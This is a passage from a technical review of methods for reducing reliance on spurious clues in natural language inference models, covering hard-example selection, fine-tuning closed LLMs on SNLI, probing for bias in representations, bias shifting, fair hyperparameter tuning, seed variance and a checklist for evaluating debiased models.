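Fine-tuning on larger datasets also costs more. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) report that fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 10,000 NLI examples costs about $5. Adding the 593,000 examples that Wu and colleagues generated would cost about $300. Stacey and colleagues therefore kept the training set at 10,000 examples and tested whether including more hard ones would improve accuracy on other datasets.

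### Examples that contradict the bias

The idea draws on earlier work with encoders. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) investigated why BERT and RoBERTa do better on HANS than models without pretraining. They found 727 MultiNLI training examples in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise but the premise does not entail the hypothesis. McCoy and colleagues had counted differently and found 261. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues used the term "minority examples" for examples like these, which go against a correlation that holds in most of the data.

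To test the importance of non-entailed pairs with high word overlap, the researchers removed more and more of MultiNLI's non-entailed pairs, starting with those with the highest overlap. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random examples had no such effect. Pretraining had therefore helped the models learn from the few examples in which high overlap doesn't mean entailment, rather than teaching them to ignore overlap.

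BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three epochs, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Researchers who stop training when in-distribution accuracy levels off may therefore stop too early.

Tu and colleagues had to know the bias to find its minority examples. Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues avoided this requirement in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) by recording which training examples a shallow model got right after each epoch. They called an example forgettable if the model got it right and later got it wrong, or never got it right. With a model that ignores word order, about 16% of MultiNLI's training examples were forgettable.

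The usual clues are much weaker in the forgettable examples. In MultiNLI as a whole, 31.5% of contradictions have a word such as "not" or "never" in the hypothesis, compared with 10.4% of other examples. Among the forgettable examples, the figures are 9.9% and 11.5%.

The researchers fine-tuned BERT on all of MultiNLI for three epochs, then on the forgettable examples alone for three more. Accuracy on HANS rose from 62.9% to 70.5%, while accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 84.4% to 83.1%. When the second round used the same number of random examples instead, HANS accuracy was 63.6%. The first round was also necessary, since BERT trained only on the forgettable examples scored 68.2% on MultiNLI, compared with 79.9% when trained on a random subset of the same size.

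Some of the HANS gain comes from predicting entailment less readily. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found that ordinary BERT could already separate HANS's entailed pairs from the others if they required a very high probability before accepting entailment. The second round of training moved the best threshold to 50%. It did not improve results on Adversarial NLI, the stress tests or the hard part of MultiNLI. Accuracy on the hard part did rise, from 76.5% to 78.0%, when the shallow model was given only the hypothesis, so knowing the bias still helped.

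Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, used a simpler procedure. They trained a model briefly, collected the training examples it misclassified, and trained a second model on the full dataset with those examples repeated several times. They divided MultiNLI into six groups by label and by whether the hypothesis contained a negation. Accuracy on the worst group, neutral examples with a negation, rose from 67.9% to 72.6%, but average accuracy fell from 82.4% to 78.6%.

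Misclassification is a crude way to find this group. The group made up only 2.2% of the misclassified examples, about twice its share of the training data, so nearly all the extra weight went to other examples. The reported rates imply that the first model misclassified roughly 30% of the training data. The method also needs some knowledge of the bias, because Liu and colleagues (2021) chose its settings using validation examples labelled by group.

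### What fine-tuning on SNLI does to a language model

Stacey and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three closed models: GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Cohere's Command R. They tested each on SNLI and 11 other test sets, and averaged the results for fine-tuned models over five random seeds. They classed a test set as difficult if GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on it after ordinary fine-tuning on 10,000 SNLI examples. This gave six difficult sets:

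- The three rounds of Adversarial NLI.
- WANLI, whose creators modelled its examples on difficult ones.
- COPA-NLI, which the researchers made from questions about cause and effect. In one example, the premise is that an item came in bubble wrap, and the hypothesis is that "It was fragile" is a likelier cause than "It was small".
- The implied entailments from INLI, where the reader has to infer something that the premise only suggests.

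The five easier sets were the two halves of MultiNLI, the rest of INLI, FEVER-NLI (fact-checking) and SciTail (school science). The table gives average accuracy for each group:

| Model | SNLI | Difficult sets | Easier sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, before fine-tuning | 85.0% | 64.8% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, after | 92.5% | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, before | 82.4% | 76.9% | 79.2% |
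| Gemini 2.0 Flash, after | 92.6% | 65.9% | 81.4% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on SNLI by 7 to 10 points and lowered it on the difficult sets by 5 to 11 points. The researchers present this as a trade-off between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy.

The scores before and after fine-tuning aren't directly comparable, though. Before fine-tuning, the models received three worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, and the GPT-4o-mini scores come from a single run. The fine-tuned models learned to give a label without any reasoning, so some of the drop may come from losing the reasoning steps, which probably matter most on difficult questions.

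Varying the amount of training data gives a cleaner comparison. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the difficult sets was 59.7% with 5,000 SNLI examples and 59.6% with either 10,000 or 20,000. On the easier sets, it fell from 81.0% to 79.6% and then 79.2% as the training set grew. The drop on the difficult sets had therefore already occurred within the first 5,000 examples.

### Four rules for choosing hard examples

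The researchers' baseline was GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on 10,000 random examples. They then replaced up to 500 randomly chosen training examples per label with hard examples of the same label, which changed at most 15% of the training set and kept the balance of labels the same. They fine-tuned the original GPT-4o-mini on each new training set.

They compared four ways to obtain the hard examples. The first three choose from a separate pool of 10,000 SNLI examples:

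- **Misclassified:** examples the baseline gets wrong.
- **Uncertain:** examples where the baseline's probabilities have the highest entropy.
- **Rated difficult:** examples to which GPT-4o-mini, before fine-tuning, gives the highest difficulty scores on a scale from 1 to 10.
- **Combined hypotheses:** three hypotheses about the same premise, joined into one. The result is a contradiction if any part is, otherwise neutral if any part is, and otherwise an entailment.

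| Training data | SNLI | Difficult sets | Easier sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 92.5% | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| Random replacements | 92.6% | 59.5% | 79.2% |
| Misclassified | 92.3% | 59.4% | 78.6% |
| Rated difficult | 92.7% | 60.5% | 79.9% |
| Combined hypotheses | 92.6% | 60.8% | 78.9% |
| Uncertain | 92.8% | 61.1% | 80.3% |

Choosing uncertain examples worked best, while choosing misclassified ones did not help. Stacey and colleagues attribute the difference to annotation errors. When they inspected 50 examples from each selection, they disagreed with the labels of 54% of the misclassified examples and 24% of the uncertain ones, compared with 4% for ordinary SNLI training data.

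The two rules can select different examples. Suppose the baseline gives neutral a probability of 98% and the other labels 1% each, but the annotated label is entailment. The misclassification rule would select this example, although the label may well be wrong. The uncertainty rule would not, because the entropy is only 0.11. If the probabilities were 50%, 40% and 10%, the entropy would be 0.94, close to the maximum of 1.10, and the uncertainty rule would favour the example whether or not the baseline classified it correctly.

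The misclassification rule also had fewer examples to choose from. If the baseline was as accurate on the pool as on the SNLI test set, it misclassified only about 750 of the 10,000 examples, half the number the uncertainty rule could add. At the error rates above, each rule would add about 400 mislabeled examples, but the uncertainty rule would also add more than 1,100 correctly labeled ones, compared with only about 350 for the misclassification rule.

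Wrong labels probably aren't the whole explanation. The researchers also tried choosing only uncertain examples that the baseline got right, which should exclude many annotation errors. Accuracy on the difficult sets was then 59.5%, no better than the baseline. They suggest these examples were too easy.

### The test with 20 seeds

With five seeds, none of the gains from these rules on the difficult sets was statistically significant. Stacey and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison between the baseline and the uncertainty rule with 20 seeds:

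| Test set | Baseline | Uncertain examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial NLI, round 1 | 66.1% | 66.9% | +0.8 |
| Adversarial NLI, round 2 | 58.7% | 58.7% | 0.0 |
| Adversarial NLI, round 3 | 55.1% | 55.6% | +0.5 |
| COPA-NLI | 56.5% | 60.9% | +4.4 |
| INLI, implied entailments | 60.4% | 60.3% | −0.1 |
| WANLI | 60.7% | 60.8% | 0.0 |
| Average | 59.6% | 60.5% | +0.9 |

The average gain was now significant, but smaller than the 1.5 points measured with five seeds. About four-fifths of the gain came from COPA-NLI, and the other five sets improved by an average of only 0.2 points.

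COPA-NLI is also the least typical of the six. All its hypotheses follow one of two templates, and the model has to compare two possible causes or effects. Better accuracy on it may only show that the model has learned to handle an unfamiliar type of question, so it is weak evidence that the model relies less on SNLI's clues. The gains were spread more evenly when the model was trained on MultiNLI. Choosing uncertain examples from MultiNLI raised the average on the difficult test sets from 56.8% to 58.2%, with no gain on COPA-NLI, although this comparison used only five seeds.

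The rule also requires the model's output probabilities. Only GPT-4o-mini provided them, so the researchers could not test the rule on their other two models, Gemini and Command R.

### How many hard examples to include

Doubling the number of uncertain examples to 1,000 per label lowered accuracy on the difficult sets from 61.1% to 59.4%, and using 1,500 per label gave 60.2%. The researchers suggest that hard examples can become over-represented, but the decline wasn't steady, and accuracy on the easier sets rose with each increase, from 80.3% to 81.1% and then 81.3%. With five seeds per setting, the best number of uncertain examples remains unclear.

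There is stronger evidence against building the whole training set from hard examples. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, fine-tuned the open models Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on three question-answering datasets. They ranked the training examples using five measures of difficulty, including the confidence and variability scores from dataset cartography, and kept subsets ranging from the hardest 1% to the hardest 75%. Random selection often did as well or better.

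They attribute this to coverage. They grouped similar training examples into clusters and measured how much each selection's distribution over those clusters differed from the full dataset's. Accuracy fell as this difference grew, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. The hardest examples tended to come from a narrow part of the data, while random selections stayed close to the full distribution.

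These results don't contradict the gain from uncertain examples, since Pandia and colleagues tested only on in-distribution data and Stacey and colleagues kept at least 85% of a random sample. They do suggest that adding some hard examples to a random sample is safer than training only on hard ones, as does the failure of BERT trained only on forgettable examples.

The right proportion may also depend on the model. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) compared models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on reasoning tasks. Examples to which a model already assigned high probability gave faster early gains, especially in smaller models, while low-probability examples became more useful for larger models with enough training. Neither of these 2026 studies tests transfer from SNLI to other NLI datasets, so they don't show whether the uncertainty rule would help a newer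 model.

### Replacing examples with synthetic ones

Stacey and colleagues (2025) also replaced up to 500 examples per label with new ones written by a language model. The model wrote premises on 51 topics, from railways to legal contracts, and a hypothesis for each premise. It then labelled every pair eight times, and the researchers kept only the pairs where all eight labels agreed.

In the simple version, the premise and the hypothesis were single sentences. In the complex version, the premise had four sentences, and most of the prompts asked for a hypothesis that drew on two of them. For example, one prompt for contradictions asked for a hypothesis that contradicts one sentence and mentions something related to another without contradicting it. Each cell gives average accuracy on the difficult sets, then on the easier ones:

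| Model | Baseline | With simple synthetic data | With complex synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.6% / 79.6% | 58.8% / 83.3% | 60.9% / 82.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.9% / 81.4% | 64.4% / 83.6% | 68.7% / 83.5% |
| Command R | 59.5% / 82.5% | 56.5% / 83.6% | 58.2% / 83.8% |

Both kinds of synthetic data raised accuracy on the easier sets for all three models. On the difficult sets, the simple data lowered accuracy for all three, while the complex data raised it for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini. The complex data did not help Command R on those sets, which may be because Command R was trained on data from GPT-4o-mini, as generating its own was too slow.

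For GPT-4o-mini, the gain on the difficult sets came almost entirely from Adversarial NLI, where accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points in each round. Its premises usually have several sentences, like those in the complex synthetic data and unlike SNLI's captions. Longer premises without the complex hypotheses also raised accuracy in the first two rounds but lowered it in the third. The model may have learned both to read longer premises and to draw harder inferences from them.

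Checking the labels made a large difference to results with the complex data. Without the requirement that all eight labels agree, GPT-4o-mini averaged 58.6% on the difficult sets, below the baseline. Most of the difference came from INLI's implied entailments, where accuracy was 50.3% without the check and 61.4% with it. Because all those items are entailments, the check may mainly have made the model more likely to predict entailment.

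Synthetic data is probably most useful when the original dataset is narrow. When the researchers trained GPT-4o-mini on MultiNLI, which already covers five genres, the simple data no longer helped on the easier sets, and the complex data raised accuracy there by only 0.3 points. Synthetic examples written for MultiNLI's own training genres improved accuracy on its matched half no more than examples on the 51 unrelated topics did.

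Synthetic examples may also introduce stronger hypothesis-only clues, as Proebsting and Poliak found. Requiring eight labels to agree wouldn't remove these clues, because a correctly labeled example can still contain one.

### Language models against encoders

Selecting examples changed accuracy on the difficult sets far less than switching from an encoder to a language model did. The encoders below trained on all of SNLI, and the language models on 10,000 random examples from it:

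| Model | SNLI | Difficult sets | Easier sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 92.6% | 42.6% | 76.9% |
| DeBERTa-large | 93.1% | 48.4% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.5% | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| Command R | 91.1% | 59.5% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 65.9% | 81.4% |

With less than 2% of the training data, all three language models beat the best encoder by more than 10 points on the difficult sets. Stacey and colleagues conclude that encoders are no longer suitable baselines for research on robustness in NLI, although they accept that encoders may still be useful where only in-distribution accuracy matters. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker on the easier sets, where GPT-4o-mini only matched DeBERTa-large.

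The definition of "difficult" depends on GPT-4o-mini's scores. Selecting the sets where that model does badly should put it at a disadvantage, so the selection is unlikely to explain the lead over encoders. But another model's scores would have produced a different grouping. Gemini scored above 70% on two of the difficult sets, and DeBERTa-large scored below 70% on FEVER-NLI, which counts as easier.

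The test sets put RoBERTa at a disadvantage, because half of the average on the difficult test sets comes from Adversarial NLI, whose writers targeted RoBERTa in two of the three rounds. But DeBERTa-large, which they did not target, still averaged only 43.9% across the three rounds, compared with 59.8% for GPT-4o-mini.

The researchers acknowledge that the language models may also have seen some of the test sets during pretraining. This is less likely for GPT-4o-mini on INLI, because the dataset dates from 2025 and they used a July 2024 version of the model. GPT-4o-mini beat DeBERTa-large by 15.6 points on INLI's implied entailments but by only 1.7 points on the rest of the dataset. Part of the larger gap could be due to GPT-4o-mini predicting entailment more often, so the clearest evidence from INLI supports a much smaller advantage than the average on the difficult test sets suggests.

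## Checking that the bias has gone and tuning fairly

A debiased model may score higher on a challenge set because it relies less on the bias, because it has learned another clue that happens to work there, because researchers chose its settings using that same set, or because of a lucky random seed. Even if its predictions have really changed, its internal representations may still encode the bias.

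### Measuring the bias in the representations

In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) tested whether debiased BERT models still encode the clues they are supposed to ignore. They froze each model and took the vector it passes to its classifier. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict from that vector whether a sentence pair contains a given clue. The probe therefore differs from the new classifiers in the relearning test for adversarial training, which predict the NLI label.

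They probed for three clues:

- **Overlap:** every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, in any order.
- **Subsequence:** the hypothesis is a string of words from the premise.
- **Negation:** the hypothesis contains one of 27 negative words, such as "nobody" and "never".

For each clue, they took all the examples that contain it and an equal number that don't, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

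Accuracy alone doesn't show how easily a probe can find the clue. With enough training examples, a probe may do well even on vectors that make the clue hard to find. Mendelson and Belinkov therefore also measured compression:

compression = uniform code length / online code length

The uniform code length is the number of bits needed to write down the probe's labels without looking at the vectors. With two equally common labels, that is one bit each. To get the online code length, the researchers trained the probe on the first 2% of the examples and used its probabilities to encode the labels up to the 3% mark. They then retrained it on that 3% to encode the next block, and so on to the end. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a label given 90% takes 0.15 bits and one given 10% takes 3.3 bits. If the clue is easy to find, the probe learns it from few examples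 and the code is short. If the vectors contain no trace of it, compression stays at about 1.

The overlap data from MultiNLI have 18,542 training examples, so the uniform code takes 18,542 bits. With vectors from an ordinary BERT, compression was 3.2, or about 5,800 bits. With vectors from one debiased model it was 4.8, or about 3,900 bits. The last column of the table gives accuracy on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs in HANS. All figures are means over five seeds, with standard deviations after ±:

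| Training on MultiNLI | Biased model | Compression | Probe accuracy | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, random weights | None | 1.4 | 59.7% | – |
| None, pretrained only | None | 1.9 | 77.4% | – |
| Ordinary | None | 3.2 ± 0.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% ± 18.8 |
| Confidence regularisation | BERT trained on a small sample | 4.6 ± 0.5 | 92.3% | 53.2% ± 14.2 |
| Focal loss | BERT trained on a small sample | 4.1 ± 0.1 | 92.2% | 57.1% ± 13.0 |
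| Product of experts | Overlap features | 4.0 ± 0.5 | 91.7% | 65.3% ± 4.8 |
| Focal loss | Overlap features | 4.0 ± 0.5 | 92.6% | 67.4% ± 9.7 |
| Product of experts | TinyBERT, frozen | 3.6 ± 0.3 | 90.9% | 63.5% ± 5.5 |
| Focal loss | TinyBERT, frozen | 4.8 ± 0.3 | 93.6% | 75.3% ± 4.8 |
| Product of experts | TinyBERT, trained jointly | 4.2 ± 0.1 | 92.0% | 73.1% ± 6.6 |
| Focal loss | TinyBERT, trained jointly | 4.9 ± 0.3 | 93.0% | 74.0% ± 5.8 |

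Ordinary training on MultiNLI makes overlap easier to find than it was after pretraining, and every debiasing method makes it easier still. Raising γ in focal loss from 1 to 4 also raised compression. The change is largely specific to the bias. When Mendelson and Belinkov probed the same models for nine general properties of sentences, compression hardly changed. For whether the subject is singular or plural, for example, it rose from 1.83 to 1.96.

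They also conclude that the better a method debiases predictions, the more accessible it makes the bias, but the evidence for this is weaker. Across seven combinations of clue and dataset, one of them for fact verification, the correlation between improvement on a challenge set and compression ranged from −0.26 to 0.76. Six of the seven correlations were positive, but each covers only six to eight models. With eight models, a correlation has to exceed 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, and the threshold is higher with fewer models, so none of the seven is significant by itself.

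There are also exceptions in both directions, so changes in compression and changes in accuracy on challenge sets are poor guides to each other. On SNLI, confidence regularisation lowered the compression of overlap from 4.6 to 4.2, while accuracy on the HANS pairs rose from 48.4% to 62.0%. Focal loss with a frozen TinyBERT raised the compression of negation on SNLI from 3.5 to 5.1, but accuracy on SNLI-hard stayed at 80.5%.

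### Does a model need to represent a bias to discount it?

A model probably has to encode word overlap to do inference well. To see that "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", it has to match the words of the two sentences and then work out who paid whom. The resulting vector is likely to show whether every word of the hypothesis had a match. Negation is similar, since a vector that left out the "not" in "The shop is not open" would be useless for inference. Mendelson and Belinkov accept that more accessible bias is not necessarily bad.

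Some loss functions also directly encourage the main model to encode the clue. Focal loss with γ = 2 can train it to treat a strong clue as evidence against the usual label, which requires detecting the clue. In a product of experts with a well-calibrated biased model, the main model only has to make no use of the clue, so focal loss would be expected to raise compression more. With a frozen TinyBERT, overlap compression was higher for focal loss than for the product on MultiNLI (4.8 against 3.6) but lower on SNLI (4.1 against 5.0), so this difference between the losses can't be the whole explanation.

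Debiasing can therefore make predictions less biased without removing information, and a high compression score doesn't show that it has failed. But the results do refute the claim that a model with less biased predictions must have learned unbiased representations. This matters most when someone plans to reuse the encoder, because a new classifier trained on its vectors, or further fine-tuning on biased data, could easily bring the bias back. If the model will be used as it is, how far its predictions follow the clue matters more.

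### Shifting from one bias to another

A model that stops following one clue may start to follow another. This is hard to detect in real datasets because nobody knows all their biases. *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* (Ravichander, Stacey and Rei, 2023) therefore introduces six small tasks with controlled clues. In each task, the model gives a pair of inputs one of two labels. Three tasks use sequences of numbers, so that BERT's knowledge of language can't help, and three use sentences.

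In one experiment, researchers planted two clues in the training data of each task. One is a word or number that tends to come with one label. The other is whether the second input repeats part of the first. They debiased BERT only against the first clue, so the repetition represents an overlooked bias.

In one task, the model has to tell synonyms from antonyms. For example, "What the group hate most is the sickness" entails the same sentence with "illness" in place of "sickness". For the word clue, the researchers changed "hate" to "like" in some of the entailment pairs and to "love" in some of the non-entailment pairs. For the hidden clue, they added "What we think" or "What we believe" to the start of both sentences, using the same opening for both sentences in entailment pairs and different openings in non-entailment pairs.

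They set the biased model's probabilities directly from the word clue instead of training a model, using 50% for examples without the clue. To measure reliance on a clue, they tested how often the model's prediction agreed with it when the clue was uncorrelated with the right answer. Agreement of 50% means the clue has no influence, and 100% means the model always follows it.

Debiasing worked against the targeted clue. Agreement was 85% to 99% after ordinary training, and 47% to 50% after reweighting or a product of experts. The table shows agreement with the hidden clue, followed by accuracy on test data that contain neither clue. All figures are averages over five seeds:

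| Task | Ordinary | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger first number | 53.4% | 59.0% | 60.3% | 58.7% | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| Larger sum | 60.6% | 90.4% | 62.7% | 56.3% | 83.0% | 80.8% |
| Divisibility of sums | 68.7% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 76.0% | 49.9% | 50.0% |
| Synonym or antonym | 75.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 82.5% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
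| Logic with "and" and "or" | 63.7% | 90.4% | 74.6% | 62.7% | 100.0% | 93.8% |
| What a pronoun refers to | 72.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 65.2% | 50.2% | 50.6% |

Reweighting and the product of experts increased reliance on the hidden clue in all six tasks. In the divisibility and pronoun tasks, which BERT could not learn at all, the debiased models followed the clue almost every time. Confidence regularisation reduced reliance on the hidden clue in three of the tasks, although Ravichander and colleagues describe the increase as consistent. This method was also less reliable against the targeted clue, where agreement ranged from 42% to 68%. At 42%, the model was treating the word as evidence against its usual label.

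Researchers who looked only at the accuracy columns could easily miss such a shift. In the synonym task, accuracy on clue-free data rose slightly under the product of experts, while the model went from following the hidden clue three times in four to following it every time. Researchers would detect this only with test data in which the hidden clue is present and misleading.

In a second experiment, the researchers planted only the word clue, so the debiased model had no other planted clue. Accuracy on the divisibility and pronoun tasks still stayed close to 50%, but on the simplest number task, reweighting raised accuracy from 86.7% to 95.5%. Debiasing can therefore help a model that is able to learn the task, but it doesn't give the model that ability.

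Adding wrong labels to the synonym task made the shift worse: models trained by reweighting, a product of experts or filtering relied more on the hidden clue. The effect was largest with filtering because it had deleted every example with the targeted clue. Ordinary models and those trained with confidence regularisation relied more on the targeted clue instead.

The planted clues are more regular than natural ones, and each dataset has only two, so real models may shift less. DeBERTa-large, a newer encoder, behaved much like BERT on the three sentence tasks. Evidence of such a shift is weaker in real NLI data. When He and colleagues debiased BERT with a hypothesis-only model, its F1 for entailment on a stress test of word overlap rose from 19.2 to 27.5, so it did not rely more on overlap than before. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues saw only a small drop on HANS after the same kind of debiasing.

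Still, a test for one bias can't rule out that the model has shifted to another. Wu and colleagues used seven test sets covering partial-input clues, logical inference and stress tests, among other things. An ordinary BERT-base trained on MultiNLI averaged 71.2%, but its scores on individual sets ranged from 53.5% to 85.5%.

*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* (2025) reports a loosely similar problem with social stereotypes in large language models. It compared four debiasing methods on ten models and found that reducing one kind of stereotype, such as gender, often affected others, such as race or religion. This is weak evidence about how often the shift occurs in NLI, because those methods change or steer a finished model and stereotypes are not clues to an NLI label.

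### Choosing settings without the target data

Most debiasing methods have a setting that controls their strength, such as γ in focal loss or λ in adversarial training. Researchers also have to decide when to stop training. If they make these choices by picking whatever does best on HANS, HANS is no longer a fair test. In a real deployment, developers may not know which clues will mislead the model or have labelled examples of the data it will process.

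Training on even a few examples like those in a challenge set can help a model do well on it. Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases*, added 500 training examples generated by the same rules as a stress test. The gap between overall accuracy on that test and accuracy on its hard examples shrank to less than 5 points. They concluded that the models had just learned the rules, and advised against using this method to make models robust. Tuning on a challenge set also uses information about how the set was built, though less directly.

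Tuning on out-of-distribution data is common. Stacey and colleagues (2025) sorted earlier methods that train on SNLI and test on MultiNLI by whether researchers had tuned them this way. They list as tuned a hypothesis-only adversary from Belinkov's group, the 2020 ensemble of adversaries, and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' product of experts and focal loss, among others. The five methods they list as untuned take other approaches, and several train on explanations. The reported gains on MultiNLI from adversaries and ensembles are therefore probably somewhat overstated.

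Other researchers varied widely in what they used:

| Work | Setting | How the researchers chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues (2019) | Strength of the learned-mixin's penalty | On the test sets |
| Clark and colleagues (2020) | Weight of the small model's own loss | On development examples from the same source as the out-of-distribution tests |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | γ = 3 in focal loss | On HANS |
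| Liu and colleagues (2021) | Settings for training twice | On validation examples labelled by group |
| Utama and colleagues | Size of the weak learner's sample | On the training data |
| Mendelson and Belinkov | γ = 1 for two of their models | On in-distribution validation data |
| Stacey and colleagues (2025) | Number of hard examples | Without out-of-distribution data |

Tuning can matter a good deal. More than a quarter of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' largest gain on HANS came from choosing γ on HANS instead of using the default value.

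Some of the benefit of tuning is luck. Suppose five settings are equally good and HANS scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, as they did for Clark and colleagues' ordinary BERT. If researchers train one model with each setting, the best of the five will on average score 2.8 points above the mean. Retraining and scoring the chosen setting with new seeds would remove this error, but not the advantage of having tuned on HANS.

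Tuning on in-distribution data avoids both problems but favours weak debiasing, because the clues improve accuracy on that data. When Mendelson and Belinkov compared γ = 1 and γ = 2 this way, they chose the weaker setting. That setting worked well enough with a jointly trained TinyBERT, which raised accuracy on the HANS pairs from 38.9% to 74.0%.

There are several other ways to choose without the target data:

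- **Use a method with no strength setting.** Plain products of experts and confidence regularisation have none, although their results still depend on the biased model.
- **Set conditions for the biased model.** Utama and colleagues required a certain accuracy and confidence from their weak learner. Mendelson and Belinkov reused those conditions on SNLI, which led them to train it on 3,000 examples instead of 2,000.
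- **Limit the in-distribution loss.** Researchers could pick the strongest setting that costs no more than, say, one point of in-distribution accuracy. The limit is arbitrary, so they should fix it before testing.
- **Tune and test on different biases.** A setting chosen on HANS is easier to trust if it also helps on a set that targets something else.

Stopping training at the best HANS score is also a form of tuning on the target. Training the baseline and the debiased model for the same fixed number of epochs is fairer.

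### How many seeds a comparison needs

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the final classifier. Accuracy on MultiNLI's matched development set was always between 83.6% and 84.8%. Accuracy on the non-entailed pairs in HANS varied far more:

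| Non-entailed pairs | Lowest | Mean | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 5% | 28% | 55% | 12 points |
| – of which subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% | 17 points |
| Subsequence | 1% | 5% | 14% | 2 points |
| Constituent | 3% | 13% | 24% | 4 points |

With 5,000 lexical-overlap pairs, the choice of test pairs would account for less than one point of this variation between runs. The runs had learned different things, which you couldn't tell from their MultiNLI scores. But on the entailed pairs, the standard deviation was never more than one point.

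These figures allow a rough estimate of how many seeds a comparison needs. If scores have a standard deviation of s points and the true difference between two methods is d points, then researchers need about

n ≈ 16 × s² / d²

seeds for each method to have an 80% chance of finding the difference significant at the 5% level. For lexical overlap, with s = 12, that means about 6 seeds for a difference of 20 points, 23 for 10 points and 92 for 5 points. The estimate is slightly too low for small numbers of seeds. Averages over all of HANS vary less. With s = 2.4, about 4 seeds are enough for a difference of 5 points, but a difference of 2 points still needs 23.

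Most debiasing papers use four to eight seeds, which is enough to detect only their largest effects. In Mendelson and Belinkov's experiments, focal loss with a frozen TinyBERT gained 36 points on the HANS pairs, with a standard error of about 9, so the gain is hard to attribute to chance. Confidence regularisation gained 14 points with a standard error of about 10, which could easily be due to chance.

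A mean and a standard deviation may also describe the runs badly. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues, who analysed the same 100 BERT models. The models that did relatively well on lexical overlap and those that failed lay in separate basins of the loss surface. A handful of seeds may fall mostly in one basin, so it is better to publish the score of every run.

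Picking the best seed on validation data doesn't solve the problem. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 runs of BERT-base on a paraphrase dataset. The 15% of runs with the best validation scores were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. If validation scores barely predict test performance on the same task, they are even less likely to predict performance on a challenge set.

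### Matching the baseline and the control

Scores probably vary with code or training settings as well as with the seed. On the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs, ordinary BERT averaged 28% over McCoy, Min and Linzen's 100 runs, 38.9% over Mendelson and Belinkov's five, and 49% over Clark and colleagues' eight. With a standard deviation of 12 points, the mean of eight runs should rarely be more than 8 or 9 points from the true mean, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the 21-point gap between the lowest and highest of these averages. A debiased model therefore needs a baseline trained with the same code, and a gain over a figure copied from another paper means little. Mendelson and Belinkov reimplemented every method they compared for this reason.

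A method may also help for reasons unrelated to bias, so it should be compared with a control that reproduces those other effects. For a filter, the control is a random subset with the same size and label proportions as the filtered data. For a second round of training on hard examples, it is a second round on random examples. For confidence regularisation, it is self-distillation without the flattening step.

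Researchers rarely run such a control for loss weights or adversaries, though it would be simple to add. They could shuffle the weights among training examples with the same label, which keeps the weights' distribution but breaks their link with the bias. For an adversary, they could shuffle its target labels to find out how much of the improvement comes from disturbing the encoder in general.

### Checklist for a debiased model

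| Ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the full in-distribution test set and on each half of HANS | Accuracy on non-entailed pairs rises while accuracy on entailed pairs falls by a similar amount |
| Agreement between predictions and the targeted clue where the clue is uninformative | Agreement is well above chance, or well below it |
| The same measure for clues that the method did not target | Agreement rises after debiasing |
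| Probe compression, if the researchers claim to have removed the bias | It is no lower than after ordinary training |
| The data behind each setting and the stopping point | They come from the same source as the test |
| The score of every run, with enough seeds for the size of the gain | The gain is less than about twice its standard error |
| A baseline from the same code and a control matched in size, label balance and training time | The control gains nearly as much |

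## Transfer to independently collected datasets

A model that follows particular clues scores poorly on SNLI-hard and HANS, so almost any shift away from those clues raises its score, even an overcorrection. Independently collected datasets were built for other purposes, and SNLI's clues may be absent from them, predict the same labels as in SNLI, or predict different ones. Debiasing improves accuracy on such a dataset only if the model labels more examples correctly without the clues than with them.

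These datasets also differ from SNLI in subject, style and labelling, which makes them a better guide to how a model will do in practice but makes the results harder to interpret. A model trained on photograph captions may fail on science sentences because their vocabulary wasn't in its training data, so a lack of improvement after debiasing doesn't show that the bias is still there.

### Predicting the premise

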